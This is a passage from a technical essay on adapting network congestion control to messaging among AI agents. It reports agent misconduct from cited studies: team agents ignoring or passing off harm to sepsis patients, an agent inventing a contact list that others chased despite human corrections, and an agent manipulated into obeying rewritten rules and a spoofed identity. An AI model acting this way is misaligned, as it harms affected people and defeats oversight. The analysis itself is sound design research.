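**Held messages** also need a rule, because they can go out of date just as messages in a full inbox do. The harness could keep them as drafts and let the agent combine, correct or delete them at its next turn. This would reduce the number of messages as well as delay them, though the agent would use some tokens rereading its drafts.

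The size of each increase determines how quickly senders recover. In the earlier inbox example, four marks cut arrivals from 12 messages a minute to six, although the recipient could handle ten. If each of the four senders then raises its rate by a quarter of a message a minute every five minutes, arrivals return to ten after 20 minutes. They will then rise above ten, because the inbox sends its first mark only after five minutes of long waits. Smaller increases would reduce this overshoot but leave the recipient underused for longer.

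Very small windows are a particular problem for agents. Chiu and Jain caution that rounding to whole numbers can prevent a rule from converging, and a window of one message cannot be halved. If 200 agents each have one message waiting for a colleague that handles ten a minute, the last message will wait 20 minutes even though every sender is already at the minimum window. To slow down further, senders would have to pause between messages.

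Hilt and colleagues note that a window also does not help when a server has a huge number of senders that each make very few requests. The introductions that Destefanis and Aste observed are similar, because none would exceed a window of one per recipient. A window that covers all of an agent's outgoing messages would spread the introductions over time but not reduce their number.

An agent whose window falls to zero needs a way to start sending again. Recipients normally send feedback with their confirmations, but an agent that cannot send will receive no more confirmations. The recipient's harness therefore has to notify the sender's harness separately when there is room again, preferably without waking the sending agent unless it has something to send.

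In a shared channel, the harness should count a post as one message per reader, because otherwise agents can get around the window by broadcasting. It also has to decide how many readers must confirm a post. If it waits for all of them, one slow agent can hold up the whole channel, but if it waits for only the fastest few, the others may fall far behind.

**Enforcement** is easier with a window than with some other methods, because the recipient's harness tracks how many messages it has received and confirmed, and can detect a sender that exceeds its limit. As with fair queueing, helper agents should share their parent's allowance. A recipient could also claim to be overloaded to avoid its colleagues. If the harness measured the inbox itself, an agent couldn't do this just by declaring itself busy.

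AIMD would even raise the limit during a slow runaway exchange, because it does so whenever it detects no congestion. One remedy is to also treat an alarm from a detector of stalled exchanges as a congestion signal. This could suit detectors with many false alarms, because a useful exchange can recover from having its window halved but not from being ended by the harness.

Multiplicative decrease might take several cuts to slow a conversation between two agents, though. If they take turns, they have only one message in progress at a time, so cutting the window from eight to four, two and one would not slow them. Only cuts below one would introduce a pause between messages.

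## Random waiting and reply suppression

A window limits how much each agent sends, but it does not stop 20 agents from each sending one message at the same moment. Networks handle this by having each sender wait a random time and cancel its message if another sender has already sent the same thing.

### Sharing a channel without a schedule

*The ALOHA System* (Abramson, 1970) described a radio network at the University of Hawaii that connected terminals to a computer. The terminals shared a channel, and overlapping transmissions destroyed each other. Each terminal sent whenever it had data. If no acknowledgement came back, it waited a random time and tried again.

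A later version, slotted ALOHA, divides time into slots that each fit one packet, and terminals may start only at the beginning of a slot. Suppose they make G attempts per slot on average, counting retries, and act independently. Data gets through only when a slot has exactly one attempt, and the chance of that is

S = G·e^(−G).

The success rate peaks at G = 1, where about 37% of slots carry a packet successfully, 37% are empty and 26% contain a collision. It falls to 15% at G = 3 and 3% at G = 5, so this too is a form of congestion collapse. Without slots, a packet can also collide with one that started just before it, which doubles the time in which a collision can occur and lowers the peak to 18%.

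Senders therefore need to hold back more when the channel is busy, but none of them can tell how many others are waiting. Ethernet, in which computers originally shared a cable, uses binary exponential backoff. In its simplest form, a message that has collided k times goes out in each slot with probability 2^(−k), so its average wait doubles with every collision.

Suppose messages from 20 senders collide. After one collision, each sender transmits with probability 1/2, and the chance that exactly one does is about 1 in 50,000. After four collisions, each transmits with probability 1/16, and that chance rises to 37%, almost exactly the maximum. The senders reach this rate without knowing how many others there are.

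### The limits of backoff

A backoff protocol is stable if its backlog keeps returning to zero within a finite expected time. Aldous proved in 1987 that binary exponential backoff is unstable at any positive rate of new messages, and conjectured that every other backoff protocol is too. *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) proved this for most protocols, and *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) proved it for all of them.

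Under binary exponential backoff, messages that have collided many times accumulate. Each one is rarely retried, but together their retries can be frequent enough to keep blocking new messages.

The theorem assumes that every message has its own sender, and that senders learn only whether their own message collided and keep trying until it gets through. Ethernet instead drops a message after 16 collisions and has at most 1,024 queues, with only the first message in each queue trying to send. Goldberg and Lapinskas point out that dropping messages after any fixed number of collisions makes every backoff rule stable but makes delivery less reliable. Senders that can listen to the channel have much better options.

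A team of 20 agents has a limited number of senders, so the theorem does not mean that its backlog must grow forever. The theorem is still a reason to limit retries. When a message is abandoned, the harness should tell its sender, because the message may have been a warning.

Agents' messages also differ from radio packets in that they do not destroy each other when sent at the same time. If 20 agents post to a shared channel at once, all 20 posts arrive, and every agent has 19 to read. The waste comes from duplicate posts. Agents do collide in other ways, such as when they overwrite each other's files or, as Agyemang and colleagues describe, when ten agents retry together and hit the same rate limit again.

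### Why copies of one model act together

Copies of one model that receive the same news and similar instructions are likely to react in the same way at about the same time. Each copy's output is partly random, but all the copies draw from the same probabilities, so if those strongly favour one action, nearly every copy takes it.

Claude agents at Anthropic duplicated each other's work while writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, a single huge task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. According to InfoQ (2026), the solution was to have GCC, an established compiler, compile a random part of the kernel for each agent. The test program, not the agents, made the random choice, and different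 agents then had different bugs to find.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of 16 agents that each had one job to run. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two. In all 12 groups using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, when the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A, the ten it rejected switched to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see those counts, because most of the rejected agents tried A again.

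Acting at random can work better than reasoning. In the dining puzzle from *DPBench*, groups of five agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs when they moved simultaneously, while a program that chose moves at random deadlocked in 13%.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) gives a formula for how correlation affects a group. If N agents each act with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the number that act is

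N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Suppose each of 20 agents reports a problem with probability 1/20, so that one report appears on average. If the agents decide independently, there is no report 36% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 between their decisions nearly triples the variance in the number of reports. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, nobody reports the problem 19 times out of 20, and all 20 agents report it the other time.

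### Where the random delay should come from

Language models are poor at choosing random numbers, so telling agents to "wait a random number of seconds before posting" may not spread out their posts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, answered 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10. If 20 agents chose their delays this way, about 19 would wait seven seconds and then post together.

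Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, as it would with separate agents, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. Results vary with the task, though. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly.

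A model can also write and run a program to generate the number. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that such programs often specify a fixed seed, the starting value that determines the sequence of numbers. Copies of a model that wrote the same program with the same seed would get the same delay.

Reasoning models sometimes use part of their input as a substitute for randomness, which can make the problem worse. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari formed groups of four agents that did best when about a third of them took part in an activity. The prompts contained an identifier with no stated purpose. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of its range.

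When each agent had a different identifier, this worked slightly better than independent random choices would on average. When the four agents shared one identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these rates to 61% and 69%. Identifiers that began with the time of creation also failed, because they all fell in the lowest third and so over 90% of agents took part.

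The agents used real random numbers correctly. When each agent received its own number, all three models tested took part if it was below a third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers. But agents may ignore a number if they aren't told what it is for. In the later experiment with two servers, GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 5.1 of eight possible jobs when the whole group received the same number and 7.3 when each agent received a different one. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents sent every request to the same server in both cases.

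The harness should therefore draw the random delay, which network engineers call jitter, and enforce it. It should draw a new delay for each agent and each event, without basing it on the clock or the message's identifier, which other agents may share.

### Twenty agents and one failed test

Suppose 20 agents notice the same failed test. Without any rule, they post 20 reports, and each is read by the other 19 agents, for a total of 380 readings. With reply suppression, each agent's harness waits a random time of up to 60 seconds and cancels the report if another one has appeared by then. If a report takes 3 seconds to become visible, some agents may still post before they can see the first one.

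Let n be the number of agents, W the longest delay and d the time a report takes to appear. The agent with the shortest delay always posts. Any other agent posts only if its delay ends less than d after the first. The delays are spread evenly over W seconds, so about n·d/W of them fall in that gap, and the expected number of reports is about

1 + n·d/W = 1 + 20 × 3/60 = 2.

The exact calculation gives almost the same answer. An agent whose delay is x posts if no other agent has a delay shorter than x − d. For x below d this is certain, and for longer delays its probability is (1 − (x − d)/W)^(n−1). Averaging over x and multiplying by n gives

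1 + n·d/W − (d/W)^n,

and the last term is negligible here. In 36% of cases there is exactly one report, since the chance of that is (1 − d/W)^n. Two reports produce 38 readings, a tenth of the original number.

Waiting adds little delay when many agents have noticed the problem. With a window W of 60 seconds, the shortest of n = 20 random delays averages W/(n + 1), or just under 3 seconds. But if only one agent has noticed, it waits 30 seconds on average. With 200 agents, the expected number of reports rises to 11, and bringing it back to 2 would take a 10-minute window. A lone observer would then wait five minutes on average. For an urgent warning, it may be better to skip the delay and accept the duplicates.

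Writing time matters more for agents than for network devices. If an agent starts writing when its delay ends and takes 30 seconds, the others see nothing for 33 seconds, and the expected number of reports is 12. Checking the channel again just before posting would bring the expected number back to 2, but the other ten agents would have written reports that they never post. It is better for the harness to post a short automatic notice, such as "reporting failure of test 14", before the model starts writing. If the full report does not follow within a minute or two, the notice should expire and the other agents' timers should restart.

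### Trickle

The same idea can govern updates that agents repeat regularly. Levis, Clausen and colleagues (2011), in *The Trickle Algorithm*, an internet standard also known as RFC 6206, define a method that small wireless devices use to keep shared information up to date. It has a shortest interval, a longest interval and a constant k, typically between 1 and 5. Each device follows these rules:

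1. It starts with an interval I between the shortest and the longest.
2. At the beginning of each interval, it sets a counter to zero and picks a random moment in the second half of the interval.
3. Whenever it hears a message consistent with its own information, it adds one to the counter.
4. At the chosen moment, it sends its own message only if the counter is below k.
5. At the end of the interval, it doubles I, up to the longest allowed.
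6. If it hears an inconsistent message, it returns I to the shortest value and starts a new interval, unless I is already at that value.

A device that hears something inconsistent still waits for its randomly chosen time before sending. If every device answered immediately, the answers could cause a storm.

Suppose 20 agents tell one another which version of their code passes the tests. The shortest interval is one minute, the longest is 64 minutes, and k is 1. If nothing changes, the intervals last 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes. When the agents' intervals start together and posts appear quickly, the group makes about one post per interval, or seven in the first 127 minutes. If every agent posted once a minute, the group would make 2,540 posts in that time. When a new version fails, the first post about it conflicts with what the other agents have, and they return to one-minute intervals.

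Trickle slows down when nothing has changed, whereas AIMD speeds up when there is no congestion. This makes Trickle useful against slow runaway exchanges. The checker agent that asked every hour whether anything was outstanding could double its interval after each unchanged answer. Over a weekend, it would then ask five or six times instead of about 50.

The settings need to match across agents. Levis and colleagues describe a network in which one device has a k of 2 and the others have a k of 1. The device with a k of 2 may send in every interval because it never receives enough messages to suppress its own. Agents with different owners could easily end up with mismatched settings.

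### When everyone assumes that somebody else has spoken

The main objection to reply suppression is that an agent may stay silent because it assumes another agent has reported the problem, and if every agent assumes this, none reports it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved less safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

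In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The safety score was the percentage of cases the program caught. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders who could not message each other. The experiment used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model in each arrangement.

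Teams running Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Another model read the transcripts and found that it was less common in teams for any agent to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away, or left it to another agent.

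The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that improvement remains after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement (percentage points) | Improvement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
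| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but does not prove that diffusion caused the gap, because the experimenters did not control the behaviours. The safety lead was one coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work.

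The evidence was weaker in a second task, where agents built a news recommender. The gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Earlier work had found a gap in both tasks, and all the models were Anthropic's.

The experiment did not test reply suppression, and agents often stayed silent because none of them had noticed the problem. On average, at least one agent noticed the missed patients in only 27% of the ordinary teams' runs on the sepsis task. But the results show that an agent cannot safely assume its colleagues have noticed a problem or will act on it.

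### Staying silent only after seeing a report

The twenty-agent rule avoids part of this problem because every agent that notices the failure plans to speak, and only an actual report can cancel the plan. The agent with the shortest delay has seen no report, so it posts. If it crashes first, the next agent posts instead. The harness needs to preserve this property:

1. When an agent notices a problem, the harness records a planned report and starts the random delay.
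2. The harness cancels the plan only when a matching report is visible in the channel. The number of colleagues who probably noticed does not count.
3. It adds the silent agent's name to the visible report, so that others can see how many agents confirmed the problem.
4. If no agent takes on the repair within a set time, the harness alerts a named lead.

The last rule is necessary because suppression guarantees that some agent will report the problem, but not that any agent will fix it. A visible report could even make agents less likely to act if each assumes that whoever wrote it will also fix the problem.

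The second rule depends on what counts as a matching report. Suppose that after a code change, 19 of the 20 agents have "Login test failed: no response" to report, and one has "Login test failed: accepts any password". The two messages look alike, but the second describes a serious security hole. With the same delays as before, the outcome depends on which reports make an agent stay silent.

| An agent stays silent after seeing | Chance that the security report appears | Expected reports in total |
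|---|---|---|
| One report about the same test | 10% | 2 |
| Five reports about the same test | 30% | 6 |
| One report with the same test, code version and error | 100% | 3 |
| One report with identical wording | 100% | Up to 20 |

The first two rows follow from the earlier formula. Each agent is equally likely to be among those that post, and requiring k reports before agents go silent raises the expected total to about k + n·d/W. Requiring more reports gives poor protection, because even five leave a 70% chance that nobody hears about the security hole. A similarity measure could fail in the same way as in the first row, since the two messages share most of their words.

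Matching on the test, version and error works much better. The unusual report always gets through, and the other 19 agents still produce only about two reports. Requiring identical wording is too strict, because agents describing the same fault in different words would all post. All agents need to use the same definition of a match. Levis and colleagues warn that if devices disagree about which messages are consistent, the network may never settle on the correct information.

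Comparing fixed fields can still miss a vital fact that has no field. Two agents might report the same error on the same test when only one has noticed that customers are already using the faulty version. Before cancelling an agent's report, the harness could show it the report already posted and prompt it to check whether anything is missing. In the twenty-agent example, this would take about 18 model calls, far fewer than the 380 readings that 20 separate reports would cause. An agent could still wrongly decide that a difference is unimportant, so reports about security or possible harm to people should go out even when they look like duplicates.

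## Whether messages are enough like packets for the transfer to work

Most of the remedies described so far come from computer networks, and few have had a direct test on agents' messages. The case for using them rests largely on an analogy with six premises:

1. **Traffic comes from outside.** Users decide what to send, and the network only carries it.
2. **Units are interchangeable.** Losing one packet matters about as much as losing another.
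3. **Loss is harmless.** The sender notices that a packet is missing and sends it again.
4. **A lower rate means a lower load.** A sender that sends less often uses less of the shared resource.
5. **There is one bottleneck.** All senders share it, and the congestion signals come from it.
6. **Senders comply.** They slow down when they receive a signal.

None of these six premises is strictly true even of networks, and no remedy needs all of them. If a premise fails for agents, it weakens only the remedies that depend on it.

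### Traffic comes from outside

Downloading a file creates a fixed amount of work for the network, even if the download takes longer when the network is busy. Agents' messages, however, can create work that no person asked for.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. It asked another agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Limiting their message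 rate might only have made the search last longer.

However, networks also create some of their own traffic. When a slow network causes senders to resend packets, the copies add to the load. Congestion control works partly by reducing this extra load. For agents, the corresponding quantity is m. When m is above 1, a rule that doubles the time between rounds of replies slows a storm's growth but does not stop it. The delay lowers m only if it changes what agents write, for example if an agent finds five messages waiting and answers them all in one reply.

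Messages can also reduce the work left to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug had learned to download research papers and explained the method to another agent, Mira. The first attempts failed because the two machines had different software and the website blocked Mira's machine. After several messages, Doug suggested an alternative address that worked. A strict limit on replies could have ended the exchange before it succeeded.

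Rate limits are therefore not enough for agents. A team also needs rules that lower m, such as replying only when mentioned, and TCP has no close equivalent to these rules.

### Units are interchangeable

A router using random early detection can drop packets at random because no single packet matters very much. Agents' messages vary far more in importance. Suppose 1,000 status reports and one warning pass through an inbox that drops 1% of messages at random. If a lost report wastes one minute of work and a lost warning wastes 10,000, the expected loss is 10 minutes from all the reports combined and 100 from the single warning.

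This also affects how to measure success. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, by Floyd and Fall, defines goodput as the bandwidth delivered to the receiver, excluding duplicates. By that definition, the HurumoAI agents' 150 messages about an imaginary offsite would probably all count as goodput, since they were new and reached their readers. Floyd and Fall recognise that a network can fill up with data nobody wants any more, such as a page that arrives after the user has lost interest, but a router cannot identify such data.

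Many of the remedies can work without discarding anything. A harness can mark messages, reorder them or ask senders to slow down, and at worst a warning arrives late. Differences in importance are a bigger problem for AIMD, because it gives senders equal shares. An agent that has found a security hole would get the same allowance as one that reports its progress every minute. A harness can exempt warnings or give some agents a larger share, but someone has to decide in advance which messages or agents qualify.

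### Loss is harmless

TCP numbers every byte, so a receiver can tell exactly which bytes are missing. An agent may have no way to tell what it has missed, and may guess instead.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. The effect is the same as if part of a message had been lost, even though every message arrived.

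In a privacy test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent named Jarvis for every email received in a 12-hour period. Jarvis listed six, then 18 when the researcher asked it to check. An agent that relied on the first answer would have had no obvious reason to suspect that two-thirds of the emails were missing.

Agents do sometimes notice gaps. When Ash received an email with no text, Ash told the sender and invited them to resend it. But an empty message is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

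The harness can make more gaps visible by numbering each sender's messages, so that a reader that receives numbers 6 and 8 can tell that 7 is missing. Numbering does not reveal facts left out of a message. For omitted facts, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass on information in a form with fixed fields. In their example, the booking agent finds the departure airport blank, stops and asks for it. A form cannot reveal that a fact is missing if it has no field for that fact, and two organisations may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

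Forms and numbering make lost messages easier to detect, but the loss can still do harm, so a harness should tell the sender when it drops a message that nothing has replaced.

### A lower rate means a lower load

Almost all internet packets are 1,500 bytes or smaller, so the number of packets is a reasonable guide to the load. An agent's message can be one line or several pages. If the number of messages were capped, an agent could still increase the load by writing longer ones, attaching files or posting to everyone at once.

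The length of messages may matter less than their number. Suppose an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens reads each message in a separate model call. It must process about 401,000 tokens to read four messages of 300 tokens, but only about 201,000 to read the same amount of text in two messages of 600 tokens, because it processes its history twice instead of four times. If the agent reads its messages in batches, most of this difference disappears.

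Broadcasting is a more serious way around a cap. An agent limited to ten messages an hour can cause ten readings by writing to one colleague, or 190 by posting to a channel with 19 other members. The sixteen-agent teams that switched to broadcasts sent no more messages than teams of eight but had over four times as much to read. Their switch shows that agents can move to broadcasting, but because they had no cap, it doesn't show that a cap would cause this.

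Attachments are another way messages differ from packets. One researcher in *Agents of Chaos* sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly. Only a very low limit on the number of messages could have prevented this.

Network senders can also get around a limit while following the rules. Floyd and Fall describe programs that split one TCP connection into several. If a program uses four connections and loses a packet on one, only that connection halves its rate, so the total falls by an eighth instead of a half. The program can then add as many as four packets per round trip instead of one. An agent could gain a similar advantage by opening four conversations or starting four helper agents.

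Floyd and Fall suggest that a router can treat all connections between the same two addresses as one. Similarly, a message window can count helper agents' messages against their parent's allowance. The window can also multiply a post's length by its number of readers, so a 300-token post to 19 colleagues uses 5,700 tokens of the sender's allowance. Agents may then leave out useful context to save tokens, and their colleagues have to ask for it.

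### There is one bottleneck

The proof that AIMD leads to equal shares assumes a single link, but agents share several resources, and a signal from one can be misleading about another. A colleague's inbox may be empty while the team's daily budget is nearly gone, so senders that adjust their rate based only on the inbox would speed up.

Some resources also run out with little warning. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember their conversations, each agent started a file that grew with every exchange. Unlike a queue, storage does not slow down as it fills. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in which agents share a fixed pool of credits for requests to an online API. Each agent uses credits freely, the pool runs out well before its daily reset, and even the agents that used very little have to stop.

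The internet has many bottlenecks too. In a simulation by Floyd and Fall, three senders that ignored congestion shared a link with one TCP connection. The three senders' packets then had to cross a second link with 9% of the first one's capacity, where a router discarded most of them. Only 10% of the first link's capacity carried packets that reached their destination. When the first router shared its capacity equally among the four senders, the figure rose to 35%, but most of the capacity still went to packets that never arrived. When Nagle proposed fair queueing, he had acknowledged the same limitation, that it makes a single router fair without making the whole network fair.

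TCP works wherever congestion occurs on the path because the sender reacts to a loss at any point. For agents, the harness could keep a separate limit for each resource and apply the lowest. If the server can run 20 agents at once, the provider's request limit allows 12, and the human reviewers can keep up with five, then at most five agents whose work needs review should run at once.

Reid and colleagues recommend something similar for human attention. An organisation sets a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer and tracks how long requests wait. When the load is too high, it delays work, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. This applies congestion control to people, but it only works if whoever sets the limits can see all the resources, which is unlikely when agents have different owners.

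### Senders comply

Most internet users never had to decide whether to slow down when the network was congested, because the TCP software on their computers did it automatically. According to Floyd and Fall, every version that met the standard had done so since 1988. The early internet was also a small, close-knit community, and software makers faced some social pressure not to release products that ignored congestion.

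Nagle had explained in 1985 why such cooperation might not last. When a router forwards packets in order of arrival, a computer gets more capacity by sending more packets. If all computers do this, they overload the network and each gets less. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

The sender doesn't have to be malicious. Nagle's comparison was with telephones that redial automatically when a call fails, which help their owner but can overload the exchange. Brazil banned them. He also saw signs that one popular workstation maker had tuned its network software to benefit its own machines. He described three kinds of solution:

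- **Cooperative:** everyone agrees to behave well. This is adequate for a small group but tends to break down as the group grows.
- **Authoritarian:** someone imposes a rule. This works when behaviour is easy to monitor and tends to fail when good behaviour is hard to define.
- **Market:** the system changes so that good behaviour benefits the sender. Nagle favoured this one, and designed fair queueing to achieve it.

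Agent collectives can use cooperative, authoritarian and market solutions, in Nagle's sense of those terms. An instruction in every prompt to write less is cooperative. A cap of ten messages an hour is authoritarian, and it is easier to check than a rule to send only useful messages. Fair queueing in an inbox is a market solution.

By 1999 Floyd and Fall no longer thought it practical to rely on every sender's cooperation. More programs were sending at a constant rate no matter how many packets they lost. In one simulation, three TCP connections shared a link with such a program. When the link became congested, the TCP connections slowed down and the program took the capacity they gave up. Users cannot see whom they are competing with, so they cannot hold one another to account. Floyd and Fall concluded that the network had to provide the incentive to cooperate.

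One proposal is for routers to look for senders that do not slow down when more of their packets are lost. A TCP sender's rate is roughly proportional to 1/√p, where p is the fraction of its packets that are lost, so if p rises fourfold, the rate should fall by half. In one version of the test, a router restricts a heavy sender if p has more than quadrupled but the sender's rate is still at least 90% of what it was. The router lifts the restriction if the sender then cuts its rate to half or less.

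A harness could do the same with congestion marks, but it would make mistakes. An agent that has just discovered a serious fault may have good reason to send more, while one that has finished its task will slow down whether or not it received a mark. A sender could also start at an unnecessarily high rate, so that it still has more than its share after halving that rate. Floyd and Fall intended their tests to catch a few bad senders among many good ones, and did not think the tests could replace cooperation.

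### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

Agents that work for the same owner usually have no reason to compete for capacity. They are more likely to break a rule because they misunderstand it, lose track of it or have no means of following it.

Ash is an example of the last problem. It kept replying after announcing over a dozen times that it was done. The dispute began when a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post without his consent. He rejected each remedy it offered and eventually demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed, but only an administrator could remove it. *Agents of Chaos* points out that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without a way to opt out.

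The harness could have provided one by no longer calling the model for new messages in that conversation. A prompt rule against replying would have been weaker, because each message would still have triggered Ash, which would have had to decide again whether to stay silent.

A prompt rule that works most of the time may not be enough in a large channel. Suppose agents are told to answer only messages that need an answer, and each follows this rule 95% of the time. Each agent then answers one unnecessary message in twenty, which brings m to 1 in a channel of 21. If the harness enforces the rule instead, adding members makes no difference.

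| | Rule in the prompt | Rule in the harness |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After the model has read the message | Can apply before the harness calls the model |
| Reliability | Depends on the model, the wording and the history | The same each time, unless the software has a fault |
| Exceptions | The agent can judge each case | Only those the designer foresaw |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can edit the instructions or persuade the agent | Whoever controls the software |

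The last row matters because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow rules in a document that the researcher could change later. Ash refused to act on the new rules about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them, and Ash eventually complied with all of them. A message limit stored in such a document would be easy to remove.

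Agents do sometimes follow their instructions and training. Another researcher tried to get an agent to pass a harmful announcement to other agents, disguising it in several ways, and the agent refused each time. This is encouraging, but the researcher made only a handful of attempts.

A weakness of enforced rules is that they apply even when there is good reason for an exception. Ash's case also shows why an agent's ability to silence itself needs limits. After more than an hour, Ash's owner said it could stay, and Ash immediately agreed. If Ash had been able to block every incoming message, it might have missed this one, and other users would have lost access to it because of one person's pressure. An opt-out should therefore cover a single conversation, expire after a while and never block the owner.

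The harness could reasonably limit how many messages an agent sends while the agent chooses which ones to send. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on each agent's rate of actions, total resource use and tool calls, but admit that the thresholds are hard to choose.

### Agents with different owners

When agents have different owners, Nagle's argument about selfish senders applies directly. Reid and colleagues warn that if one organisation tells its agents to hold back, other organisations' agents will quickly take what they leave. They cite simulations in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint is not enough and that the shared system has to enforce limits, for example through quotas or prices.

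They also recommend hiding the thresholds for automatic limits so that agents cannot exploit them. This conflicts with congestion control, which relies on warning senders early. One compromise is to send congestion marks openly and keep only the final cut-off secret.

Any limit per sender, including fair queueing, depends on identifying senders correctly. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of Ash, an agent. In a channel where the researcher and Ash had already spoken, Ash noticed the deception because the researcher's account number had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false identity. Software that checks account numbers would treat both cases the same way.

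Some senders intend harm. An attack called CORBA showed that hostile messages can spread through a group of agents and block its work. AIMD offers little protection because a hostile sender can ignore congestion signals. Reid and colleagues advise agents on the open internet to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker.

### How much to rely on the analogy

Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that the mismatches between agents and networked computers "sharpen the usefulness of this analogy". Designers can apply existing theory where the two behave alike, and use it elsewhere as a baseline for measuring how they differ.

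Their own work includes an example. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, states that if a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.9 and five workers, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to about 3.6 times. Teams with assigned tasks gained most on the most parallel jobs, as the law predicts, but fell short of the limit. Two of the three models accounted for most of the shortfall, so comparing the teams with the limit revealed a difference between models that the law alone would not predict. Congestion theory could help in the same way. If agents using AIMD did not settle at the equal shares the theory predicts, a designer could check whether some were writing longer messages or broadcasting more.

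A critic could reply that the same experiments support avoiding the problem through central planning or a fixed structure. Teams that divided the work themselves had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with four for teams with assigned tasks. Agents in the self-organised teams overwrote one another's files and started functions before the parts they depended on were ready. However, these teams lost less time waiting for slow colleagues (a median of 1.42 seconds per round, compared with 2.64). An agent that finished early could take over work that another agent had not started.

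These results support assigning tasks in advance more than they support a live controller, because the experimenters fixed the assignments before the agents began. A live controller would have had to work out the assignments itself and could have become a bottleneck.

Reid and colleagues also advise organisations to consider whether a fixed sequence of model calls could do the job before they use autonomous agents. If the sequence is fixed, agents cannot trigger extra replies, so a message storm cannot start. Their recommendations depend on who controls the system. A single organisation can impose limits on its whole system, while several organisations need a shared agreement and common monitoring. On the open internet, an organisation can reliably control only its own agents.

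Writing from the MIT Media Lab points towards more decentralised coordination. In *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, Chopra (2025) imagines two million agents that all try to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale and crash the website. He calls this a digital stampede and argues that smarter individual agents would not prevent it. He proposes that agents pass small signals through their networks of contacts. If an agent learned that several groups were moving away from Friday's concert, it could suggest Tuesday before the rush began.

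The essay offers no measurements, and its solution could cause the problem it is meant to solve. If every agent receives the same signal, they may all choose Tuesday. Similarly, in the two-server experiment, agents that could see the number of requests switched servers together. The signals would need to differ between agents, or each agent would need its own random number to decide whether to move. For this kind of problem, Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect, with automatic pauses if too many agents act alike.

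Fixed structure and Chopra's proposal suit different situations. A company with five agents and a known task can assign the work and avoid most of the messages. Two million ticket buyers have no common manager to assign anything, so they need local rules or limits that the ticket seller enforces.

The following table lists the premises each remedy depends on and what can help when they do not hold.

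| Remedy | Premises it needs | What helps when they fail |
|---|---|---|
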